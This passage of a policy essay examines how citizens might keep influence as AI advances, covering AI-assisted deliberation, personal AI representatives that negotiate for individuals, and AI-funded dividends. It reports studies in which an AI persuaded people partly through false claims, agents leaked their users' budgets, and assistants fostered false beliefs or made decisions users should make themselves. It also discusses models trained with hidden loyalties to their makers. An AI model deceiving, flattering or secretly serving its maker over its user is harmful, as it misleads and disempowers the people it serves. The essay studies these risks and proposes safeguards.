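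In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which partners had made things up.

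Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also vanished. The participants were paid survey volunteers talking to strangers, so the AI might do worse against a friend or a trusted doctor.

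Even so, a temporary shift of a few points can decide a vote. Persuasive AI could help a small charity compete with a rich lobby, but the researchers also describe how it could concentrate power. The richest campaigns might have the best models. Even if everyone had equal access, AI companies could decide which positions their models argue for. An AI that coaches people before a public consultation is especially well placed to influence them, because they expect it to be neutral.

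The results suggest two inexpensive safeguards. A consultation could limit how much an AI may write to each participant, though an AI that writes no more than a champion debater may still be as persuasive as the debater. It could also hold a second vote several months after the first, when most of the effect of a single conversation would have worn off. A second vote would be less effective against a campaign that talked to people every week.

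### What a transition plan would have to specify

To give citizens lasting influence, a plan would need to specify who runs the deliberation tool, who audits it, and what the government must do with the result. A plan that only calls for AI-assisted deliberation would probably produce more consultations like California's.

An electoral commission would be better suited to run these tools than a ministry or an AI company. A ministry that wants to automate its benefits offices, for example, shouldn't write the question citizens discuss or choose the model that summarizes their answers. The commission could have models from different companies summarize the same opinions and publish any important differences. It would also need to verify that participants are real people, select them at random, and have a budget that the government can't cut because it dislikes a result.

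The auditors should come from outside the commission. They would need the original opinions with names removed, the instructions to the model, and the rejected drafts. They could also test the system on a copy of the consultation, for instance by adding 30 opinions about wheelchair access to 1,000 others and checking whether the summary mentions the subject. Participants should judge for themselves whether the summary represents them. Asking another chatbot to grade it isn't enough, because *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the ratings of general-purpose models matched human ratings only weakly.

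The government's duty to act on the results of a deliberation should depend on the decision. A city could promise to follow the result when residents divide a local budget, since a mistake would be small and easy to correct. For national policy, a law could require ministers to answer each recommendation within 90 days and let citizens go to court if they don't. vTaiwan's process also required answers, but set no deadline. Some decisions, such as handing a whole category of official decisions to AI, should trigger a consultation automatically. In every case, the duty should apply to what people voted for, because a model's draft has no authority until they approve it.

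A government with a duty to answer can still say no. Swiss citizens have a stronger right, which lets them force a national vote on a new federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. A transition plan could give a representative citizens' assembly the right to force a national vote on laws that transfer power to AI. This right wouldn't depend on anyone's labour, and one country could adopt it without waiting for others. The state would have to hold the vote and honour the result, so lawmakers would do best to put the right in the constitution while governments still need their citizens.

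## AI representatives that bargain for individuals

An AI representative is an AI system that advises one person and acts in their interests. It could negotiate a lease, appeal a loan refusal, or warn its user that a new law would weaken their vote. Unlike a mediator, which looks for what a group has in common, a representative takes its user's side, as workers need when their employer plans to replace them.

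Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, argues that AI representatives would resolve most of the problem if everyone had a good one early enough. The intelligence curse is the closely related worry that governments and companies will neglect people whose labour they no longer need. The post is more of an outline than a worked-out policy. Greenblatt wrote it in about an hour and a half, for people who worry about these problems more than he does.

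He expects representatives to help in two ways. They could copy whatever powerful actors do to stay powerful, for instance by investing their users' savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money. They could also notice when shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters were losing control of a government, and warn them in time to act.

Greenblatt ranks measures by how much they would achieve for the effort. He supports redistribution and preserving democracy, but thinks work on them now would achieve less. He is more sceptical of spreading AI through the economy or building tools that make people more productive, because companies already have huge incentives to do both and faster growth would speed up development of the AI that replaces people. He thinks research on aligning whole societies could wait until people's AI representatives were able to do it for them.

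This ranking assumes that well-advised people could win redistribution for themselves. But they might need a secure income before they could bargain well for anything else.

### Mandatory interoperability

A few companies make the most capable models, and a representative built on one of them inherits any loyalties its maker trained into it. If the maker also sold insurance, the representative might steer people towards it, and they would struggle to notice. Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to give third parties deep technical access so they can adapt and realign the models.

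Most customers can only give a model written instructions. Greenblatt wants outside developers to have much more:

- Full fine-tuning, which continues a model's training and can change any of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.
- Forward and backward passes of the developer's choice. A forward pass runs text through the model, and a backward pass calculates how changing each weight would change the result.
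- Per-token losses, which score each word or piece of a word separately. A developer could penalize the exact point where an agent reveals its user's budget and leave the rest of the reply alone.
- Added heads and probes, small components that read the model's internal activity. A probe might help detect when a model recommends a product for a reason it doesn't disclose.

The AI company could provide this access itself, with outsiders checking that it hadn't tampered with anything. Or it could hand its weights to several secure third parties, which would make sabotage harder but give thieves more places to steal them. Either way, somebody would still have to block uses such as designing bioweapons, and the company couldn't be allowed to write terms of service that gave it control over all other uses.

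Many firms could then offer different versions of the same powerful model and compete over which was most loyal to its user. The AI company would still earn money each time someone used its model, so it would have less reason to resist this arrangement than a law forcing it to publish the weights.

Greenblatt compares the idea to rules that separate telephone networks from the companies selling phone service. In the mid-2000s, Britain's regulator got BT to run its local lines through a division that had to treat rivals equally, and within a few years competing broadband providers were using millions of those lines. The EU's Digital Markets Act is a less encouraging example. It has required WhatsApp to open itself to rival messaging services since March 2024, but when WhatsApp's owner, Meta, began offering this to European users in November 2025, only two small services took part.

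AI companies could also comply slowly, for instance by opening access to last year's model while using a better one themselves. Greenblatt wants companies to release models more often for this reason. A law could require companies to provide access to each model they make from the day they start using it commercially.

A commenter on his post doubted that fine-tuning would help, arguing that models are already helpful and that most people could include any personal data in their instructions. The commenter added that AI companies are powerful because they make large profits and keep the best models to themselves, and that fine-tuning changes neither. Another commenter replied that competition among fine-tuned versions could drive down prices, which is right but a modest benefit. Access to fine-tuning seems more valuable for removing hidden loyalties than for personalizing a model or shrinking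 its maker's profits.

### What happens when a stronger agent meets a weaker one

Jan Kulveit replied to Greenblatt a few days later in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Kulveit thinks representatives would help a little, and the original paper on gradual disempowerment recommends something similar. But companies and governments would have AI too, and could afford far more of it.

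A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but the company still relies on people, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit its best employee. Kulveit expects this to change when the person has only a cheap model with little computing power and the company can run its best model for as long as needed. His research group tried to study such contests experimentally but cut the work back for lack of money.

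In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer's agent knew the list price and its own budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles over 50 products and five budgets, with up to 30 rounds of offers. To measure the cost of mismatched agents, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing in the table completed.

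| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the list price | Change in what the buyer paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | About 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | About 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | About 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | About 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | About 8% less |
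| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | About 7% less |

A two percent loss is small on one purchase, but it would add up to $1,000 a year for a household that spends $50,000. Sellers with weak agents lost much more. That could matter because the largest thing most people sell is their labour, although nobody knows whether the pattern for cars and houses would hold for wages.

Weak agents also made expensive mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, while the better models did so in at most 3%. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

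Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone, and one of them bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees exchanged the goods from one version of the experiment, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

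Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20.

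People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so a person with a weak agent couldn't make up for it with better instructions.

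The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own products. A company negotiating with strangers would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak agent. Both experiments still support Kulveit's concern that unequal agents produce unequal deals, though the weaker side lost only part of the value.

### Speed and patience

A capable agent can still lose in a market that rewards speed over the quality of offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, and businesses' agents answered them. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer.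 This would favor a large company that could afford to answer first every time.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in simulated supply chains. The most capable models captured 98.9% of the available joint gains, mid-tier models 96.4%, and the least capable 91.0%. But how the two sides divided those gains depended largely on their patience and on which company made the model.

A standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how important patience can be. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay makes the money worth less to them. Suppose a worker with rent to pay values money one round later at 90% of what it is worth now, while a firm values it at 99%. If the firm makes the first offer, its share is:

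(1 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 92%

The worker gets 8% of the sum in this model. Both sides already bargain perfectly, so a more skilled representative couldn't improve the result. If the worker could be as patient as the firm, they would divide the sum almost equally. This is a good reason to doubt Greenblatt's ranking, because an assured income may improve someone's bargaining position more than a better representative would.

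### What would people bargain with?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a representative could do for a manual worker whom robots outperform at everything. Such a worker would have nothing to offer, however good the advice was.

Investing well would help people who already have something to invest, but the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth. If their representatives matched everyone else's returns, they would keep that 2.5% share and lose their wages. If their investments grew by 8% a year while a large company's grew by 10%, their wealth relative to the company's would fall by about 42% in 30 years. A commenter on Kulveit's post thought such a gap likely, because some of the most profitable strategies require a lot of starting capital.

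People without savings would still have votes and legal rights, some of which they rarely use because doing so takes time. When a bank's automated system refuses a European a loan, the applicant can contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and an AI representative could write the appeal in seconds. However, a bank that received a million such appeals would probably have another AI answer them. People would win some cases they would otherwise have dropped, but fewer people would take part on either side.

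Representatives would therefore have to be available while people still have power to use, which is Greenblatt's condition. The commenter who asked about the manual worker thought this was impossible, because companies and governments with expert staff will use AI better than ordinary citizens do until it can outperform skilled people. By then, the commenter thought, ordinary citizens will already have lost their leverage.

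This dilemma leaves out the period in between, because an AI can be good enough to read a contract, compare pension plans or explain a bill in parliament years before institutions stop needing most people's work. That period may have already begun, since the agents in Project Deal could trade competently while nearly all adults who wanted a job still had one. Another commenter pointed out that powerful groups disagree with one another. For example, a party out of office might support a law on AI representatives because its rivals opposed it.

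*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that timing is less worrying, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and if everyone were losing power, everyone would want to stop it. But people's desire to keep their influence could grow while their ability to demand it shrank.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

Kulveit's other main objection is that a company can build its agents to share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal representatives would pursue different goals. Separately owned firms may also be able to coordinate. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that competing landlords used its software to pool confidential data and keep rents high. RealPage settled the following year without admitting wrongdoing.

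An AI representative's loyalty to one person can make cooperation harder. Suppose 1,000 tenants of the same landlord could resist a steep rent increase together, but the landlord offers a discount to the first 100 who sign. A representative that serves only its own tenant should try to get the discount. If all the representatives rush to sign, no one is left to resist the increase.

One reply in the discussion of Kulveit's post was that representatives whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. For instance, each representative could promise to hold out on the condition that 700 others made the same promise. Organizers can already do this on paper, but finding 700 people and checking their commitments takes months, while software could do both in an afternoon.

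There is little evidence yet on AI that bargains for unions or consumer groups, but results from simpler tools suggest that bargaining as a group works. In 2018, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, had a price comparison service negotiate a special tariff for about 50,000 customers on expensive default deals. About 22% of them switched, compared with under 3% of a control group, and those who switched saved roughly £300 a year each. A supplier would lower its price for the chance to win thousands of customers at once, so each customer didn't need a highly skilled negotiator.

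In 2020, workers for the American delivery company Shipt also pooled information, sending screenshots of their pay to a text-message tool built by a researcher at MIT. The combined data showed that about 40% of the participants were earning less under the company's new pay formula. The workers could take this evidence to journalists, but it couldn't make the company negotiate.

Antitrust law can prevent individuals from pooling their AI representatives. American employees may bargain together, but independent contractors who do so risk breaking the law. Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain collectively in 2015, but in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that state law did not shield the arrangement from an antitrust challenge. A transition plan could include an antitrust exemption for individuals who pool their representatives to bargain with a larger company. The exemption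 would cost almost nothing, one country could adopt it alone, and tenants and consumers could use it even after their labour had lost its value.

### Who pays, and who is in control?

If a representative cost $20 a month to run, providing one to each of about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $65 billion a year. A government could afford that, but individuals would still be at a disadvantage when bargaining with large companies. A company that spends $100,000 on computing power to perfect a contract for ten million customers spends one cent per customer, and no individual could match that effort. A consumer group could match it by analysing the contract once for everyone who had to sign it.

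Public funding is a problem because the government could use it to control the representatives. The same commenter who doubted the timing predicted that the government would insist on representatives being loyal first to its laws, which it could then rewrite. This would be an especially bad form of burden shifting, because people would depend on the state for the adviser who was supposed to warn them about the state.

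A commenter on Kulveit's post suggested that the government run an equally powerful AI representative for each person and ban more powerful private ones. The representatives would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament the size of the population. This proposal would do the most for equality, but it would put every citizen's representative under one authority.

Public defenders are a precedent for publicly funded AI representatives. The state pays these lawyers to argue against its own prosecutors, yet they owe their loyalty to the client. A plan could give citizens vouchers to spend on a representative from any approved provider, and put the same duty of loyalty into law. It would also need to make conversations with a representative confidential, since courts generally protect what people tell their lawyers but not what they tell a chatbot. Governments could also underfund the representatives,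 as many American states have done with public defenders for decades.

Kulveit concludes that people would need both AI representatives and a state committed to empowering them. The vouchers would depend on such a state, as would every right a representative tried to enforce.

### Would people choose the most loyal representative?

Competition between providers would produce loyal representatives only if customers could tell which ones were loyal. Project Deal suggests that people can't easily tell when an agent gets them a worse price. Companies can also exaggerate what their products can do. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI worked as well as a human lawyer.

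A representative might also serve people badly by flattering them or by making decisions they ought to make themselves. *Who's in Charge?* measured how often similar problems already occur. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or let the AI make decisions that should reflect their own values.

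Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and sent them, and a few came back to say that the message "wasn't me".

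These figures measure the risk of harm. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since people rarely return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. The study covered only one company's assistant and looked at each conversation separately. A representative that spent years handling someone's money, job applications and vote would have many more opportunities to replace their judgement.

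Users also gave the risky conversations more approval than average. A provider that trained its representatives on customer ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that weakens people's judgement. The researchers used 360 prompts designed to invite such replies to test a scoring model of the kind that companies use in training. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the problem by much.

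Asking customers again months later would reveal some problems that don't show up in immediate ratings. Users who showed regret about something they had done rated the conversation well below average. But those who had come to believe something false rated theirs above average, so later ratings wouldn't reveal those cases either.

An independent tester could check loyalty more directly. It might secretly offer a representative a commission for recommending a bad pension, or give it the same case twice with only the seller's name changed, and publish how often the representative failed its user. It could also test whether the representative asked what its user wanted before giving its opinion on a marriage or a vote. For large or irreversible decisions, the law could require the representative to explain the main alternatives and wait for the user's answer. This would slow decisions somewhat,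 but it would give people regular practice at deciding for themselves.

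## Taxing AI output to pay a dividend

An AI dividend is a regular payment to all citizens, funded by a tax on AI output or profit. It would strengthen the bargaining position of workers, who are in a weak position when they have rent to pay, however capable their AI representatives are. Plan A funds its Citizen's Dividend from an economy that nearly doubles in a year. Anyone proposing a dividend for today's economy has to work out who would owe the tax and whether it would raise enough money to matter.

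### The Bores plan

In April 2026, Alex Bores proposed an AI Dividend as part of his campaign for Congress. Bores is a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He compares the dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three possible triggers for the payments: a sustained fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), a squeeze on wages in affected industries, and a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. Once the economy crossed a threshold, payments would start without a political decision. The money would come from three sources:

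- A modest tax on commercial use of AI, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.
- Warrants in the leading AI companies, which would give the government the right to buy shares at a fixed price well above today's. If that price were $500 and the shares rose to $1,500, the government would gain $1,000 a share. If they never passed $500, it would gain nothing.
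- Changes to the tax code that would make it cheaper to hire people and reduce the tax relief on AI investments that lead to less work.

Some of the revenue would go to Americans as direct payments. The rest would pay for retraining, education and government oversight of AI. Bores's article doesn't specify a tax rate, payment amount, trigger level or agency to run the programme. The Internal Revenue Service could probably make the payments, since it sent out about 160 million pandemic payments within a few months in 2020. It had more trouble reaching people who didn't file tax returns, and there would be many more of them if most people stopped working.

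The choice of trigger is important because the official unemployment rate leaves out people who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for work. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from the summer of 2026 that would tax AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment. In the most severe scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and labour force participation falls by 4, so the bill's trigger would miss roughly two-thirds of the job losses. Bores's participation trigger would include them, but participation also falls as a population ages, so a law would do better to track participation among people aged 25 to 54.

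Unlike a tax that takes effect only after a trigger, the House bill's tax starts at a low rate even when unemployment is 5% or less, so officials could learn to collect it before anyone depended on the revenue.

Political groups funded by AI billionaires spent heavily against Bores, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member (Fortune, 2026). The field was crowded and party leaders backed Lasher, so the spending may not have decided the result. But Bores argues that the chance to pass such a plan will shrink as AI companies get richer, and his campaign is some evidence that he is right.

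### What to tax

Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers with an AI model rented from an AI company. The government could tax what the AI company earns from the insurer, the tokens the model processes, the chips it runs on, the insurer's savings on wages, or the profits of either business.

Companies count revenue differently, even though it looks like the easiest of these to measure. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this is why reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent sales projected over a year) at both $50 billion and $70 billion. A tax based on the companies' accounts would treat identical sales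 differently, but a tax on the amount the customer pays would not.

Tokens are harder to tax fairly. A fixed charge per token would fall most heavily on the cheapest models, and developers could respond by designing models that break text into fewer, longer tokens. The House bill instead taxes the value of the tokens at 2%, or revenue from AI services at 3%, whichever raises more. Both amounts fall when AI companies cut prices to compete. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

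The bill also covers certain transactions between affiliated companies, which would make it harder to avoid the tax by supplying AI to a subsidiary. The bill would probably not reach an insurer that downloaded a free model and ran it on its own machines. A tax on computing power would reach that insurer, and large data centres are difficult to hide. However, companies can build them abroad, and the tax would apply equally to chips used to replace claims handlers and chips used to search for new drugs.

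A tax on the wages the insurer saves would target job losses directly, but officials would have to estimate how many people the insurer would have employed without AI. A new insurer that had never hired claims handlers could say it had replaced nobody. Bores's plan to reduce tax relief for investments that lead to less work has the same difficulty.

Cutting taxes on employment would avoid it. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates that the US will tax the returns on new business equipment at only about 6%, and that removing payroll taxes would make workers about 15% cheaper to employ. They warn that removing those taxes would weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security pensions, which helps protect the pensions politically.

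Taxing unusually high profits would discourage useful AI the least, because a company would owe nothing until it was extremely profitable, but the tax would raise nothing today. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. A 10% levy on revenue would have raised $1.7 billion from Anthropic alone, but it would have quadrupled Anthropic's loss if the company couldn't pass the cost on to customers.

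An early proposal to share AI profits was voluntary. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked AI companies to make a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. One threshold they discussed was annual profits equal to 1% of world output, which is now more than a trillion dollars. They hoped companies would sign while such profits seemed unlikely, because the promise would then cost them almost nothing.

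No leading AI company has publicly signed one. OpenAI had a similar rule, which capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but the change shows how easily a company can renegotiate a promise once profits look likely.

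| What the government taxes | Yield | How companies could avoid it | Effect on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Small today, but grows with sales | Run free models on their own machines | Raises prices for paying customers |
| Tokens | Similar to revenue if the tax depends on their value | Redesign tokens, if the tax is a fixed charge on each | Discourages heavy use, including useful research |
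| Computing power | Starts as soon as data centres operate | Build abroad | Encourages efficient models, but slows research too |
| Automated labour | Depends on estimates of jobs lost | Start new firms that never hire | Discourages replacing people |
| Excess profit | Nothing today, possibly enormous later | Shift profits to other countries on paper | Probably small |

All the taxes on AI companies share a weakness, because most of the gain from AI may go to the businesses that use it. If AI companies compete hard on price, the savings from automation will show up in the profits of insurers, banks and shops. Dynan and colleagues also point out that it would be difficult to define an AI firm, or to work out how much of an ordinary firm's profit comes from AI.

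A transition plan could begin with a small levy on what customers pay for AI, because this would raise some money immediately. Companies could later deduct the levy from a tax on very high profits. As AI spread to every industry, broader taxes on capital or consumption would have to raise most of the money.

### What a levy would raise

Press reports based on unnamed sources implied that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annual revenue of about $135 billion by September 2026. A 10% levy on that would give each of 270 million American adults $50 a year.

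Newer figures hardly change the result. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to a person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

| What the levy applies to | Amount taxed | Rate | Yearly payment per adult |
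|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies' third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four | $108 billion | 10% | $40 |
| Latest annualized revenue | $131 billion | 10% | $49 |
| The same, with OpenAI's sales counted by Anthropic's method | $151 billion | 10% | $56 |
| A much larger AI economy | $9 trillion | 20% | $6,700 |

These sums assume that the levy covers the companies' sales worldwide, that sales don't fall in response, and that all the money goes to the dividend. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. On the latest annualized figures, that would pay each adult about $15.

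The $9 trillion in the last row is a little under a third of today's US GDP. AI companies could not pay a 20% levy on that output from profits alone unless they became much more profitable. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, even after the company excluded stock-based pay and some charitable costs. Companies would raise their prices, so citizens would pay for part of their dividend as customers. People who spent little on AI, directly or through other products, would still receive more than they paid.

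Even $6,700 would not be enough to live on. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Paying only adults would cost about $4 trillion, which a 20% levy would cover only if AI output reached $20 trillion.

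Voters still have the leverage to win a dividend, but few will campaign for $15 a year. They might care more about a law that fixed their share of future AI revenue, and such a law would cost the companies little at first.

### The federal budget under four AI scenarios

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would affect the US budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%.

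| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 39% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
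| Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP |

Growth helps the budget in every scenario, but the last scenario has twice as much additional productivity growth and gets no extra benefit from it, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume that half the new capital income will come from ordinary new investments, taxed at about 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high returns, taxed at about 28%. The average is 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. Households in the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% on all their income. If the extra income came from both their labour and their capital, and the government taxed it at that rate, debt would fall by 94% of GDP instead of 49%.

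This gap could pay for a modest dividend. In the last scenario, the economy ends up about 35% larger than it would have been without the extra productivity. For a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of today's, that would be an extra $10.5 trillion a year. Raising the tax on that income from 15% to 25.9% would bring in about $1.1 trillion a year, or about $4,200 per adult. The actual amount would probably be lower, because investors would invest less or move their money abroad.

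The government couldn't safely promise to spend the rest of the improvement. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this for decades. They don't say how likely any scenario is. Even the most severe scenario is mild compared with Plan A, in which most people lose their jobs.

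Voters might also prefer jobs to payments. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. Of those surveyed, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. The House bill would spend its revenue on jobs in construction, infrastructure, and care for children and older people. Care jobs have one advantage over a dividend as protection against disempowerment, because carers can strike, which would affect families who want a human to look after their parents.

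### Would the government still need its citizens?

The strongest argument against an AI dividend is that it would make people depend on the state, which could threaten to stop paying those it no longer needed. Political scientists have studied a similar arrangement in oil-rich countries. They call a government that relies on income from resources such as oil a rentier state, and many of them think it has less reason to share power because it doesn't have to persuade people to pay taxes.

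In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. He found signs that their governments kept taxes low, spent freely on supporters and paid for stronger security forces.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the claim that resource income makes countries more authoritarian. They argued that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't isolate the effect of oil, because the two countries differed long before anyone found it. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases from the 19th century, and found no such general tendency. In some of their tests, resource income seemed to make countries more democratic.

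Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 with an explanation that fits both results. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalized their oil industries and collected the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but only from about 1980. This strengthens the objection to an AI dividend, because the government would collect the money from the levy too.

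Experiments on individual citizens have also had mixed results. Laura Paler (2013) found that Indonesians prompted to think of their local government's money as tax revenue monitored the government more closely than those prompted to think of the money as a windfall. But in a 2019 study in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people demanded as much accountability for oil revenue and foreign aid as for taxes. These experiments measure whether people want to hold a government to account, but a government that no longer needed its citizens might ignore them anyway.

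On balance, the evidence supports taking the danger seriously, but not as inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, and Andersen and Ross found that oil helps dictatorships survive, not that it makes democracies collapse. But Norway's government still needs people to teach, police and run hospitals. An AI-funded government might need hardly anyone, so the risk may be greater than the experience of oil states suggests.

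The objection is weaker as an argument against paying a dividend at all. If AI does most of the work, the government will have to rely on taxes from AI companies or their owners whether or not it shares the money. Cancelling the dividend wouldn't make the government depend on its citizens again, and it would leave them poorer and less able to organize or support an opposition party.

### Making the dividend hard to stop

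Writing a payment formula into an ordinary law gives people little security. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, using a formula set by state law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, ruling that legislators must approve the money each year. Social Security pays out without a yearly vote, but Congress can change the benefits at any time. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to their benefits.

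A constitutional right to the dividend would be harder to remove than one created by ordinary law. In the US, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and repealing it would require the same majorities. The amendment should guarantee a share of AI revenue instead of a fixed sum. Iran began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month in 2010, when that was worth about $45. The government kept paying, but inflation reduced the payment's value to a few dollars within a decade.

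Every adult should also have a right to the same payment, from an agency whose officials can't decide who deserves it. At no extra cost, this would prevent a government from quietly cutting off a protester's dividend, and cutting off everyone's would unite the country against it.

Some development economists have suggested that oil-rich countries pay the revenue to citizens first and then tax some of it back. The government would have to ask citizens for money again, and they would see how much it took. With AI, the agency might pay each adult $6,700 and the government might then tax back $2,000. People can reduce the government's income from wage taxes by stopping work, but they would have to break the law to reduce its income from this tax. Still, the tax might keep voters interested in how the government spends their money, as the Indonesian experiment suggests.

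All these rules work only if courts can overrule the government and officials obey the courts. A plan that includes a dividend therefore also needs human officials, soldiers and police who could refuse an order to stop the payments.

### Payments across borders

If an American airline replaced a call-centre worker in Manila with an AI model from an American company, a US levy on the sale would help pay a dividend to Americans, but the worker would get nothing. The Philippines would lose the tax on her wages and, because both companies were American, would have no sale of its own to tax.

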